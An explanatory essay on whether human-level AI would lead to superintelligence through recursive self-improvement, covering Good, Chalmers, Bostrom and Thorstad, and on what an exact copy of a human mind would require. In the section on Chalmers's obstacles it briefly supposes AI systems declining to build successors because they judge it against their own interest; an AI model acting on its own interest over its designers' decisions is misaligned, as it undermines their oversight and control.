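# Whether human-level AI leads to superintelligence, and whether superintelligence could copy human minds exactly

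## What the two claims say and how they are connected

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often join two claims. The first is that AI as capable as a person could take over the work of improving AI, and so would soon lead to AI far more capable than any person. The second is that this more capable AI could easily simulate human minds exactly, including the mind of a particular person.

People who agree that AI will help build better AI still disagree about the first claim because they disagree about how much it will help. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) presents a mathematical model that places human-level AI at 0.50 and superintelligence at 0.80 on a single scale of capability, both values chosen for illustration. It then varies how strongly capability feeds back into research. Without strong feedback, getting from human-level AI to superintelligence takes 72 years.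 With the strongest feedback it takes less than half a year, and even then the runaway phase ends, because progress in the model gets harder as capability rises. These figures are not forecasts, but they show how far apart two people's expectations can be when they disagree only about the strength of the feedback.

Even a superintelligence might be unable to copy a human mind exactly, because the obstacle may not be a lack of intelligence. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, think it unlikely that AI will level off near human ability. But they list "uploading" human brains, which means moving minds from brains to computers, among the things that even AI far beyond human level might not manage. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical roadmap from Oxford University, explain that a software model of a brain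 has to leave out detail below some level, and that it is faithful only if the missing detail makes no difference to how the brain runs. If the brain has no such level, a faithful model is impossible, however intelligent its builder is.

### Human-level AI, superintelligence and the loop between them

Human-level AI is AI that can do about everything an average person can do with their mind. Most researchers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI, but they define it differently. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, whom Musser (2026) interviewed for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, distinguishes breadth from level of ability. He considers a pocket calculator superhuman but narrow, and the first large language models (programs that learn to predict text) general but barely articulate. On that view, general AI arrived years ago, but human-level AI needs both breadth and a human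 level of ability. Genewein and colleagues set the threshold at median human performance on most cognitive tasks. They expect the first system that reaches it to be superhuman at many of those tasks already, because current models are much better at some tasks than others.

There is no generally accepted test for AGI, as the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, called the release the beginning of "the AGI era". Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company NVIDIA, then declared that "AGI has arrived". Neither gave a definition or a threshold. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of command-line tasks. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon'* that Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind,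 has put AGI two to three years away.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the most capable human across nearly all intellectual work. Its definitions also differ in how much ability they require. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003), defines a superintelligence as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills and general wisdom. This excludes chess programs, and also the scientific community, which is too loosely knit to count as one intellect. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) suggested a system at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Genewein and colleagues require it to outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010,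 and to do so at least ten times faster. A more demanding definition makes it harder to establish that human-level AI leads to superintelligence, because AI would have to improve more. It also makes it easier to establish that superintelligence could copy human minds exactly, because the system doing the copying would be more capable.

Recursive self-improvement connects human-level AI to superintelligence. AI helps build better AI, which then helps build still better AI, and this can happen at any speed. A language model that writes training data for its successor is an example, even if the gain is small. An intelligence explosion is recursive self-improvement strong enough to compress years of AI progress into months or less. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* divides explosions according to what the AI has to improve. In a software explosion, better programs and training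 methods are enough. An AI-technology explosion also needs better chip designs, and a full-stack explosion needs AI to improve chip factories as well. Factories take much longer to build than software takes to train, so an explosion that needs more of these improvements is likely to come later and be slower.

### Good's feedback process and the word "singularity"

The British mathematician I. J. Good (1965) gave the classic statement of the loop in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design successors better than itself. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine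 would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many later quotations omit that condition. Good expected the first such machine to contain vast artificial neural circuitry and all later ones to be designed by ultraintelligent machines. He also thought it more probable than not that someone would build one before the year 2000. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) reproduced Good's central passage, including the definition, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*.

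The word "unquestionably" makes the claim in that passage a strong one. Even if a machine can design a better machine, later improvements may be smaller or come more slowly.

Good did not use the word "singularity", but the mathematician John von Neumann had used it in conversation in the 1950s for a point that accelerating technology seemed to be approaching, beyond which human affairs could not go on as before. Vinge applied the word to superhuman intelligence, first in a 1983 article and then in the 1993 essay, where it means the point at which "our models must be discarded" because minds greater than ours are driving events. He expected that point between 2005 and 2030. The inventor Ray Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) brought the word to a much wider public, and his name has become attached to a different idea, accelerating change. On this view, advances in technology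 speed up further advances, and technology improves along smooth, typically exponential curves, so a forecaster can extend the curves to estimate when AI will reach a given level.

Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguished these meanings in a 2007 essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Accelerating change, Vinge's horizon and Good's explosion support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. For example, a forecaster who extends today's curve of computer speed to 2099, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, is making a prediction that a strict version of Vinge's horizon rules out. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace after faster minds take charge of it, which contradicts a strong version of Good's explosion. In Yudkowsky's own strong version, which borrows from nuclear physics, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further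 improvement of similar size.

Chalmers adopted Good's sense in 2010 and restated the reasoning as a formal argument with numbered premises. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) introduced the subject to general readers and asked how people could set up the starting conditions to survive an intelligence explosion. From here on, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion in Good's sense.

Mathematicians use "singularity" more strictly, for a quantity that goes to infinity in a finite time. On paper, AI progress could produce one. Suppose AIs redesign the hardware they run on, and each doubling of its speed takes them two years of their own working time. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … is 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four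 years. Chalmers notes that this is physically impossible. An intelligence explosion does not require it, since growth can be very fast for a while and then flatten. This report always calls the infinite case a "mathematical singularity".

### What "exactly" could mean

The second claim raises two questions, the first of which is whose mind the AI has to simulate. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a generic emulation, which shows the full range of human behaviour and can learn as a human does, from an individual emulation, which resembles one particular brain more than any other and keeps most of that person's memories and skills. An engineer who only needs a humanlike mind can build any mind within the wide range of normal people, whereas copying a given person requires matching that person's mind. Even the individual standard requires keeping only "most" memories, so an emulation could meet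 it without being an exact copy.

The other question is what an exact copy of a mind has to match. We can imagine three copies of a woman called Ruth, who teaches the cello, remembers the smell of her grandmother's kitchen and taps the table when she is about to disagree.

A physical duplicate matches Ruth's complete physical state, down to every molecule. Sandberg and Bostrom think that a one-to-one material copy of a brain would meet all their tests of success, except possibly the test of being the same person. They also think it probably requires far more detail than necessary, because thought and behaviour seem to depend on structures larger than single atoms.

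A functional copy matches Ruth's mental processes closely enough that the differences are no larger than her brain's own noise. To see why noise comes into the definition, it helps to separate a simulation from an emulation. A simulation reproduces a system's outputs. An emulation also reproduces the inner processes that produce them, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom put this in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of Ruth's brain at time t. One rule, f, combines that state with an input I to give the next state, and another rule, g, turns the state into an output O:

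x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t)).

A computer with its own rules F and G simulates the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a set tolerance. It emulates the brain if F is also the same rule as f once the brain's states are translated into the computer's.

Taken strictly, the definition probably rules out copying any brain. In a chaotic system, tiny initial differences grow until the outputs no longer match, and as few as three neurons can behave chaotically. But brains are noisy, and people still think coherently. If Ruth's day could be rerun from this morning, her neurons would fire in a different pattern, but she would still be Ruth. So Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's noise. A copy that met this standard might choose tea on a morning when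 Ruth chose coffee, but it would only do things Ruth might have done.

A behavioural copy matches what Ruth says and does, whatever goes on inside it. The natural check is a personalised Turing test, in which people who know her well try to tell from the answers whether they are dealing with Ruth or the copy. A system with nothing like her brain inside could pass if it had learned her turns of phrase and opinions thoroughly enough.

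Success with one kind of copy is weak evidence about a more demanding kind. If Ruth's brother exchanges letters with the behavioural copy for a month and cannot tell it from his sister, that does not show that anything in the machine corresponds to her memory of the kitchen. A proof that nobody can ever make a physical duplicate would not rule out a functional copy. Chalmers raises two further questions about uploads, which in this case are whether Ruth's copy would be conscious and whether it would be Ruth. No degree of matching settles either question by definition.

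### Two links, and why either claim could stand alone

Chalmers uses brain emulation to argue for the first claim. If the brain is a machine, he reasons, and if people will one day be able to emulate that machine, then human-level AI is possible, because an emulated human brain would be an example of it. The emulation could be of any healthy brain and would have to reproduce human behaviour only approximately, which is much less demanding than copying Ruth exactly. Past a certain point, though, a more faithful emulation of Ruth would be more like her but no more intelligent. To get beyond the human level, engineers would have to run emulations faster, run many at once, alter them or learn from them how to build something else. The leading systems of 2026 came from machine learning, another of the routes that Chalmers listed, so the first claim no longer depends much on brain emulation.

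The other link is from superintelligence to copying. Bostrom argued in 2003 that a superintelligence would be so much better than people at research that it would quickly develop any technology we can now foresee. The likely examples include very powerful computers, an end to ageing, and uploading, by which Bostrom meant scanning a particular brain and running the same algorithmic structures on a computer to preserve memory and personality. In Ruth's case, that would be close to a functional copy, and it wouldn't require a physical duplicate. The argument assumes that uploading is possible, and it is about how soon a superintelligence would work out the method, not how much labour and computing each copy would then need. "Easy" could refer to working out the method or to making each copy.

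Either claim could be true without the other. AI might go from human level to superintelligence in a few months, and it might still turn out that no scanner can extract what matters from Ruth's living brain, or that the brain has no level of detail at which a model can safely stop. The second claim is about what a superintelligence could do if one existed, so it could be true even if AI took two centuries to get from human level to superintelligence, or never did. Neuroscientists might even make a good functional copy of Ruth, which would be a human-level AI, without help from a superintelligence and without setting off an intelligence explosion.

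As of December 2026, AI systems can port a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. In November, they helped produce a machine-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for 167 years. Human researchers still set the agenda, supply the initial strategies and interpret the results, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026).

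## The argument from human-level AI to superintelligence, premise by premise

Good's passage moves from a machine that can design better machines to an intelligence explosion in a single sentence. Chalmers divided that move into three premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise to deny:

1. Equivalence: there will be human-level AI before long.
2. Extension: if there is human-level AI, AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human will follow soon after.
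3. Amplification: if there is AI more intelligent than any human, superintelligence will follow soon after.

Chalmers calls the three levels AI, AI+ and AI++, and adds "absent defeaters" to every line of the argument. A defeater is anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacity to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision to stop creating them.

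The timescale is loose, since "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. The argument could therefore be sound even if superintelligence arrived forty years after human-level AI, without an intelligence explosion. The economist Robin Hanson thought the conclusion too weak to matter, because human intelligence is rising anyway, with IQ scores going up by about three points a decade. In 2012, in a reply to 26 commentaries in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, Chalmers answered that three centuries at that rate would add 90 points. That might take people past today's most intelligent human, but the gap would be far smaller than the one between a human and a mouse.

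### Up to the human level and past it

For the first premise, Chalmers relied on brain emulation, as described above, and on evolution. He argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who can plan, should be able to produce it much faster. By 2012 he gave the evolutionary argument only a secondary role, partly because Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom had pointed out that anyone who asks how easily intelligence evolves must live where it did, however rare that is. Its appearance on Earth is therefore weak evidence that it is easy to produce.

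Critics such as John Lucas, Roger Penrose and Hubert Dreyfus deny that a conventional computer could match the human mind. John Searle and Ned Block deny that matching human behaviour would be enough for having a mind. Chalmers avoids both disputes by allowing the AI to be any kind of machine and measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. In 2010 he said he would be surprised if human-level AI arrived within thirty years. Leaders of AI companies now disagree about whether it has arrived or is two or three years away, so the argument now depends more on its other two premises.

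The case for extension starts from the observation that engineers soon improve on almost every computer product. Chalmers expects the same of human-level AI, provided that it comes from an "extendible method", meaning one that people can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Anyone who grants that the method is extendible has in effect granted that AI above the human level will follow, so the premise depends on which method produces human-level AI.

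Some ways of making intelligence are not extendible. Human reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but Chalmers points out that better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation is not clearly extendible either, because improving an emulation of Ruth, the cello teacher, eventually just makes it more like her. Running it a hundred times faster would let it do a month's thinking in about seven hours, but Chalmers does not count speed as intelligence.

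Emulation could still satisfy the premise indirectly, if fast emulated researchers soon found an extendible method. Chalmers expected machine learning to be extendible from the start, because engineers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. The engineer Igor Aleksander objected that designing something smarter than ourselves would require complete knowledge of our own minds. Chalmers replied that machine learning might take a quite different route from human intelligence. The success of machine learning has supported him so far, since engineers have trained language models without a complete understanding of human psychology.

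The extension premise could also fail if a method is easy to improve up to the human level but hard to improve beyond it, for example because it learned mostly from human work. Chalmers finds it implausible that our ability to create intelligence runs out at exactly our own level. That is a judgement about likelihood, and the definition of an extendible method provides no evidence for it.

### Why the size of each gain matters

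The third premise contains Good's feedback process. Call the first AI that is smarter than any human AI₁, and call its creator AI₀. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. AI₂ is then a system that AI₁ creates and that is at least δ more intelligent than AI₁. AI₃ stands in the same relation to AI₂, and so on. Chalmers reasons by mathematical induction:

1. If there is AI smarter than any human, there is an AI₁.
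2. Whenever there is an AIₙ, there will be an AIₙ₊₁, absent defeaters.
3. If there is an AIₙ for every n, there will be superintelligence.

The first line is true by definition, and the third holds because equal steps eventually cover any distance. The second is the substantive one, and Good's passage supports only the weaker claim that each machine can design a better one, possibly by a tiny amount. To guarantee steps of at least δ, Chalmers needs the proportionality thesis, the assumption that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

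Suppose that AI₁ is 10% more intelligent than its creators and that superintelligence means a hundredfold increase, Chalmers's example figure. If the thesis holds and every generation gains another 10%, intelligence after n generations is 1.1ⁿ times the creators' level, and the hundredfold increase comes at the 49th generation. If the gains are instead 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on, every machine still improves on its creator, but the product 1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 × … never exceeds about 1.21, so the sequence never reaches superintelligence.

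| First gain | Each later gain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | the same | a hundredfold after 49 generations, with no ceiling |
| 10% | half of the one before | growth stops at about 1.21 times the start |
| 10% | nine-tenths of the one before | growth stops at about 2.65 times the start |
| 100% | nine-tenths of the one before | a hundredfold after 9 generations; growth stops at about 3,500 times the start |

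In the last row, the first gains are so large that AI reaches superintelligence even though returns diminish at every step. The proportionality thesis would therefore be sufficient for the conclusion, but it isn't necessary. Chalmers himself points out that the thesis has to hold only for one class of AI systems, and only for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that if each increase is exponentially smaller than the last, the series approaches a limit. Chalmers replied that his argument defines every step as an increase of at least a fixed amount, δ, so smaller steps do not count. His reply answers the objection to the logic, but it does not show that machines capable of such steps will exist.

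Percentages also require a scale, and there is no agreed scale of intelligence that extends beyond humans. If we measure the same machines in the first row of the table by the base-10 logarithm of their scores, creators who scored 100 on the original scale score 2 on the new one, and the 49th machine scores about 4. A hundredfold increase has become a doubling. Chalmers accepts that some rescaling will almost certainly make the argument fail, and answers that the scale must agree well enough with our intuitive sense of intelligence. That is reasonable, but intuition is a poor guide to whether one mind is 10% or 5% more intelligent than another.

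The induction also sets no timescale. If each system takes a year to produce its improved successor, 49 generations take about half a century, but if each takes a month, they take about four years. Chalmers expects short generations because the AIs will run on hardware much faster than brains. But according to *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a roadmap for research on recursive self-improvement, a larger gain in one generation does not necessarily shorten the next, and the increasing work of checking that a new system is better may lengthen it.

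A teacher at one of Chalmers's talks offered a parody of the argument that shows why proportionality matters. A superteacher surpasses all existing teachers at teaching. Teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Nobody expects this to happen. A teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and the pupils' brains limit what any teacher can achieve. AI designers can change the "brain" as well as the lessons, which may be the important difference. But Good's argument has the same form in both cases, so evidence about AI design is needed to show that the gains do not shrink from one generation to the next.

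### The argument without the word "intelligence"

Some researchers doubt that intelligence is a single property, or that one measure could cover both humans and machines. Chalmers therefore restated the argument using two capacities, G and H. G is any capacity that amplifies itself, such as the ability to write programs. H is a capacity we care about, such as scientific reasoning, that rises when G rises.

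Let G(x) be how much of the first capacity a system x has, and let G′(x) be the highest level of G that x could give to a system it creates. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold. We can create a system with more G than we have, and from then on any increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in G′:

G′(a) / G′(b) ≥ G(a) / G(b) whenever G(a) > G(b).

Suppose humans build a system with 1.1 times their own programming ability. The second condition implies that the best system it can build has at least 1.1 times the ability of the best system humans can build, so it can create a successor with at least 1.21 times human ability. After n generations, the systems have at least 1.1ⁿ times human ability, as before.

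The link from G to H can be much looser. For any level of H, there only has to be some level of G that guarantees it. If a hundredfold rise in scientific reasoning took a thousandfold rise in programming ability, it would take 73 generations of 10% gains instead of 49. Chalmers adds that G may raise H indirectly. For instance, better programmers might be better at creating happy systems even if they are not happier themselves.

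This version avoids the objection that "intelligence" has no definite meaning, since people can test programming ability. It also meets the philosopher Daniel Dennett's objection that any measure humans devise would be too centred on humans. Chalmers replied that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about, so an explosion in it would still be enormously important. But the restatement still depends on the proportionality thesis, now expressed as the inequality for G and G′, so anyone who uses it has to name a capacity and show that the inequality holds for it.

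### The obstacles that Chalmers accepts

Chalmers groups the ways the argument could fail by which part of it they affect. Structural obstacles prevent any interesting capacity from amplifying itself. There might be little room for intelligence above the human level, though he doubts this because it would be surprising if evolution had recently come close to an upper limit. Humans might be unable to create anything smarter than themselves. Or returns might diminish, as in the series that stops at 1.21. He considers diminishing returns the most serious structural obstacle.

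Chalmers replies to the objection about diminishing returns that a 10% gain in ability could lead to breakthroughs that make the next gain larger than 10%. As evidence, he suggests that Alan Turing was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing of importance. He also argues that even if intelligence stopped growing, faster systems, and more of them, could have much the same effect. He imagines a system that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses in the Manhattan Project achieved in five years, and places it at least as far above us as we are above dogs. This second argument is plausible for work that consists of thinking, but much less so for work that has to wait for experiments.

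Another structural worry is that gradual improvement could get stuck, like a climber who reaches the top of a small hill and can go no higher without first going down. Chalmers replied that designers can also notice a promising kind of system that is quite different from the current one and build it directly. The logician Selmer Bringsjord argued that a machine limited to ordinary computation can never create one that goes beyond it, and concluded that superintelligence is impossible. Chalmers answered that superintelligence does not have to go beyond ordinary computation. Bringsjord had given no reason to think that humans are close to the limit of what ordinary computers can do.

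Correlation obstacles concern the link between G and H. For example, programming ability might explode while the ability to settle a war or run a laboratory hardly changes. Chalmers considers it an open question how strong the link is, but suspects that enough capacities will rise together to make the explosion interesting.

Manifestation obstacles leave the capacity in place but stop anyone from using it. They may be situational, such as a disaster or a shortage of energy, or motivational, such as a ban. AI systems might also decline to create successors, because their designers made them unwilling or because they see that it is not in their interest. Chalmers thinks motivational obstacles are the most likely reason for the process to stop, although he does not think it obvious that there will be any. When he asked cadets and staff at West Point whether the United States would block the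 research, the consensus was that it would not, because a foreign power might then succeed first.

The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, who heard Chalmers present the argument at the City University of New York, was scathing about it in an article on the website of IEET, a technology think tank. He complained that Chalmers had not defined AI, AI+ or AI++, had not specified G, and had shifted the burden of proof to his critics. He thought the phrase "absent defeaters" reduced the claim to "X is true (unless something proves X not to be true)".

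In the published paper, Chalmers answers much of this criticism. He defines the three levels, suggests programming ability for G, and says explicitly that not everything that would prevent a singularity counts as a defeater. If machines lack the capacity to improve on themselves, for instance, the argument is wrong. The complaint about defeaters still has some force, because he counts shortages of resources as defeaters and admits that the line between a blocked capacity and a missing one is blurry. His conclusion could still be true if AI stayed at the human level for a century because chip factories could not keep up, since it covers only what AI systems would do if nothing got in their way. A forecast also has to account for the obstacles.

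### Thorstad's case against the growth assumptions

Chalmers counted about seven of the symposium's 26 commentaries as wholeheartedly sceptical and about four as wholeheartedly in favour. He found it "a mild disappointment" that nobody had focused on the proportionality thesis, since he thought the success of his arguments might depend largely on it. The philosopher David Thorstad focuses on that thesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He is willing to assume that general intelligence is a coherent idea and that AI may approach the human level, but he disputes how fast and for how long AI would improve after that.

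Thorstad criticizes the hypothesis that the intelligence of self-improving AI will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. Ordinary exponential growth may be too slow for this. A thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2% a year, and 20 years even with a doubling every two years. Thorstad observes that most advocates therefore assume the growth rate itself rises. Past trends of accelerating growth have often ended. World population grew so fast in the twentieth century that a model published in 1960 predicted it would reach infinity by 2026, but the United Nations now expects it to level off at around 11 billion.

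Thorstad argues that a claim this strong starts out improbable, so its advocates need to give strong evidence for it rather than just show that nothing rules it out. He then gives reasons to expect a slowdown. Good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. One slow component can also hold up a whole process. If the steps that take up nine-tenths of an algorithm's running time become instantaneous, the algorithm runs only ten times faster. Energy, money and the laws of physics set limits too. Exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance at chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction.

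The last reason is weaker than it looks, at least for chess, because the Elo scale used to rate players is logarithmic. A lead of 400 points corresponds to odds of about ten to one, and 800 points to about a hundred to one. Linear growth in rating is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning, though not necessarily in intelligence. Thorstad faces the same difficulty as Chalmers, since whether growth looks linear or exponential depends on the choice of scale.

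Thorstad has two objections to the Turing example. First, it comes from a single, very favourable moment at the beginning of computing, when nobody had yet made the easy discoveries. Even if proportionality held then, that would not show that it holds for the fortieth generation of self-improving machines. *What Improves, Who Drives It* similarly argues that gains over a few generations of recent systems do not imply sustained acceleration. Second, the example confuses intelligence with design ability, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but could not have designed a computer. Replacing intelligence with design ability throughout, as the G version allows, does not solve this problem, because it is not obvious that Turing's machines had any ability to design machines.

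Both objections succeed. The Turing example illustrates how a gain in ability could have a disproportionate effect, but it is hardly evidence that dozens of gains will follow one after another.

### How much growth the conclusion needs

Chalmers can reasonably reply that his conclusion is weaker than the hypothesis Thorstad attacks. If each generation takes one year, gains of 10% per generation compound to a hundredfold increase in 49 years, without any rise in the growth rate. That fits "within decades", so the lower prior probability of accelerating growth does not count against his conclusion. But someone still has to show that the gains will stay at 10% for 49 generations, or that the early ones will be large enough to make up for a later decline.

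Kirk-Giannini and Davidson (2025), in *Rebooting the Singularity*, answer Thorstad partly by distinguishing a weak version of the hypothesis from a strong one. They argue that the weak version is much better supported and nearly as worrying for AI safety. The talk *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly argues that the most extreme scenarios are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could credibly change AI's capabilities within a short time in ways that matter for safety.

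Thorstad rejected this move in *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an October 2025 interview for Into AI Safety. He described the weak version as saying that AI will improve without accelerating and need not end up orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and called it "an entirely different claim that needs an entirely different discussion". The weak version may be more useful to discuss for safety policy. But if Thorstad's description is right, establishing it would not show that human-level AI leads to superintelligence.

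Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* is more explicit about the mechanism:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort applied to improving AI. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to raise the AI's intelligence by one unit. If AI does the designing, and its effort rises in proportion to its intelligence, I, then constant recalcitrance makes the growth rate of I proportional to I, and growth is exponential. Bostrom also considers recalcitrance that falls as 1/I. The rate is then proportional to I², which produces a mathematical singularity. In his example, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is up a thousandfold after 17.9 months and reaches infinity at 18 months.

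Bostrom supported his claim that recalcitrance would fall with the history of computing, in which capacity doubled about every 18 months under what he took to be roughly constant effort. Thorstad replies that keeping up the pace of chip improvement took about eighteen times as much research in 2014 as in 1971, so recalcitrance was rising. He is right, and this removes Bostrom's historical support for the faster curve. Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance include the possibilities that an AI could be trained on the whole Library of Congress and that a single software insight could be the last one needed. Thorstad accepts that more data would help but sees no reason why it would produce superintelligence, and he finds no evidence that such an insight exists.

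Even if recalcitrance rises, optimisation power may rise faster. Suppose that a doubling of intelligence also doubles recalcitrance. To keep growing by the same percentage, AI now has to add twice as many units of intelligence, each of which takes twice the effort, so it needs four times the optimisation power. It could get that if each system did twice as much useful research and cost half as much to run, so that a company could run twice as many. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* derives a similar condition, in which feedback has to make up for the productivity that research loses as problems get harder. Rapid progress alone does not show that AI meets the condition, because a large enough human research effort could also produce it. In the interview with Into AI Safety, Thorstad acknowledged that some models produce explosive growth, but said that critics of his paper had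 seldom answered him with one.

The calculation assumes that twice as many copies do twice as much research. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson make a similar assumption in their model. When Kirk-Giannini presented the paper online, a reader objected that each new human researcher brings different training and ideas, whereas a second copy of an AI brings nothing new. Kirk-Giannini asked the reader to imagine a gifted engineer called Ava and a machine that duplicates her. The copies start out identical, but they can retrain and develop ideas of their own. A company that hires ordinary engineers instead has to settle for weaker candidates as it grows. The reader agreed that a few Avas would add output roughly in proportion to their number, but predicted that a company staffed entirely by Avas would become a "literal groupthink factory" in which everyone had the same blind spots.

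## How much room there is above human intelligence

A company staffed entirely by Avas might outdo every human company even though no single Ava was more intelligent than the original. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* distinguishes three ways AI could be far more capable than people, according to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to the book. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and does best at work that divides into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans cannot do in practice, even if it is no faster than they are. Chalmers thought it would be surprising if evolution had stopped close to an upper limit, but that doesn't establish how much room there is for each kind.

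### Speed, numbers and quality

Speed is the easiest advantage over human intelligence to argue for, because the argument starts from measurable facts about hardware. Bostrom's book, as summarized by Shortform, says that neurons fire at most about 200 times a second and that nerve signals travel at about 120 metres per second. A modern processor goes through a few billion steps a second, at least ten million times as many. Electronic signals can approach the speed of light, which is about 2.5 million times the speed of a nerve signal.

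These ratios do not mean that an AI would think ten million times faster than a person, since one processor step does very little, while billions of neurons work at once. The clearest difference is in how many steps can run in sequence. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) cites a rule of thumb from neuroscience that if neurons fire about a hundred times a second, anything a person does in one second takes at most a hundred sequential steps. A 2013 processor could run about 10¹⁴ sequential steps in a day. By comparison, a conversation that ran without a break for 150,000 years, at one sentence every five seconds, would contain only about 10¹² sentences.

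Making a mind faster doesn't by itself make it smarter. The AI researcher Marcus Hutter made this point in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) by imagining a simulated society that runs faster and faster. If its surroundings speed up at the same rate, the inhabitants notice nothing, and each problem takes them as many thoughts as before. Only people outside see rapid progress. Yudkowsky agrees that sped-up humans would not be superintelligences. But whether speed is enough depends on the definition of superintelligence. A large, fast population of human-level AIs might meet the standard set by Genewein and colleagues, which is to outperform tens of thousands of experts. It would not meet Chalmers's standard, which is to be as far above us as we are above mice.

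Adding members helps a group only if they can combine their work. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of thousands, who discussed their moves in an online forum under the guidance of four chess masters. Yudkowsky blames the team's loss on the slowness of human speech, which AI systems could avoid by exchanging data directly. But adding members can also make a team of AI systems perform worse. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of AI forecasting programs with ten professional forecasters on the platform Metaculus, using a score on which zero means a tie. A team of the ten best programs scored −0.26, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08. Identical copies of one excellent system, like the Avas, would at least have no weak members.

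Quality is the hardest form of superintelligence to picture, because we would have to imagine thoughts that we cannot have. Chimpanzees apparently cannot represent the number thirty-seven, and perhaps some ideas are similarly beyond us. Greg Egan's novel *Schild's Ladder* (2002) supposes the opposite, that any human-level mind can think about anything thinkable. This resembles the result in computer science that one universal computer can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. In a comment on Häggström's blog post *The libraries of Babel, Mendel and Turing* (2015), a reader argued similarly that although only experts can read some mathematics papers, there are no mathematical results that only clever people can understand.

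Yudkowsky replies by imagining a person who cannot understand linear algebra but has endless paper and patience. This person could simulate John von Neumann by hand and still not understand linear algebra, because any understanding would be in the simulation on paper. Even if a human reader could understand every finished proof, there would still be plenty of room for a better mind, since following a proof is much easier than finding one.

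The computer scientist Thore Husfeldt, whose essay Häggström was discussing, accepted that some possible program far exceeds human intelligence but doubted that anyone could find it. Nearly all strings of characters are useless as programs, and there are far too many to try them all. Evolution reached the human brain through a path of small improvements, but Husfeldt thought that nobody knew how to recognise or follow such a path, and that machine learning was an unlikely one. Häggström replied that the space of programs must have structure that a search can exploit, or nobody could write useful software. Events since 2015 favour Häggström, because training a neural network is a search by small improvements and has taken AI to around the human level. This does not settle how much further such a search can go.

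### What the human lead over apes shows

People on both sides have looked to evolution for evidence because it is the only process known to have produced human minds from simpler ones. Human brains are about four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference in ability comes from better algorithms. Whether or not he is right, our ancestors did not need a hundredfold increase in brain size to get from stone tools to science. That counts against any theory in which each small gain in intelligence needs a huge increase in hardware.

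Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation allowed the same thinking with 19%. If further thinking were of little benefit, natural selection would favor the lower energy use and brains would shrink. Instead, our ancestors' brains grew as their algorithms improved, so further thinking must have remained worth the energy. He concludes that intelligence did not become steeply harder to improve on the way to the human level, and he knows of no reason why it would just above that level.

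The argument is better evidence for the direction of the returns than for their size, and Yudkowsky himself says we can learn very little about their size from fossils. Neanderthals may have had bigger brains than ours, which suggests that the pressure for larger brains had weakened by then. Natural selection also favors intelligence only insofar as it leads to more surviving children, and von Neumann, whom many colleagues considered the most intelligent person alive, had only one child.

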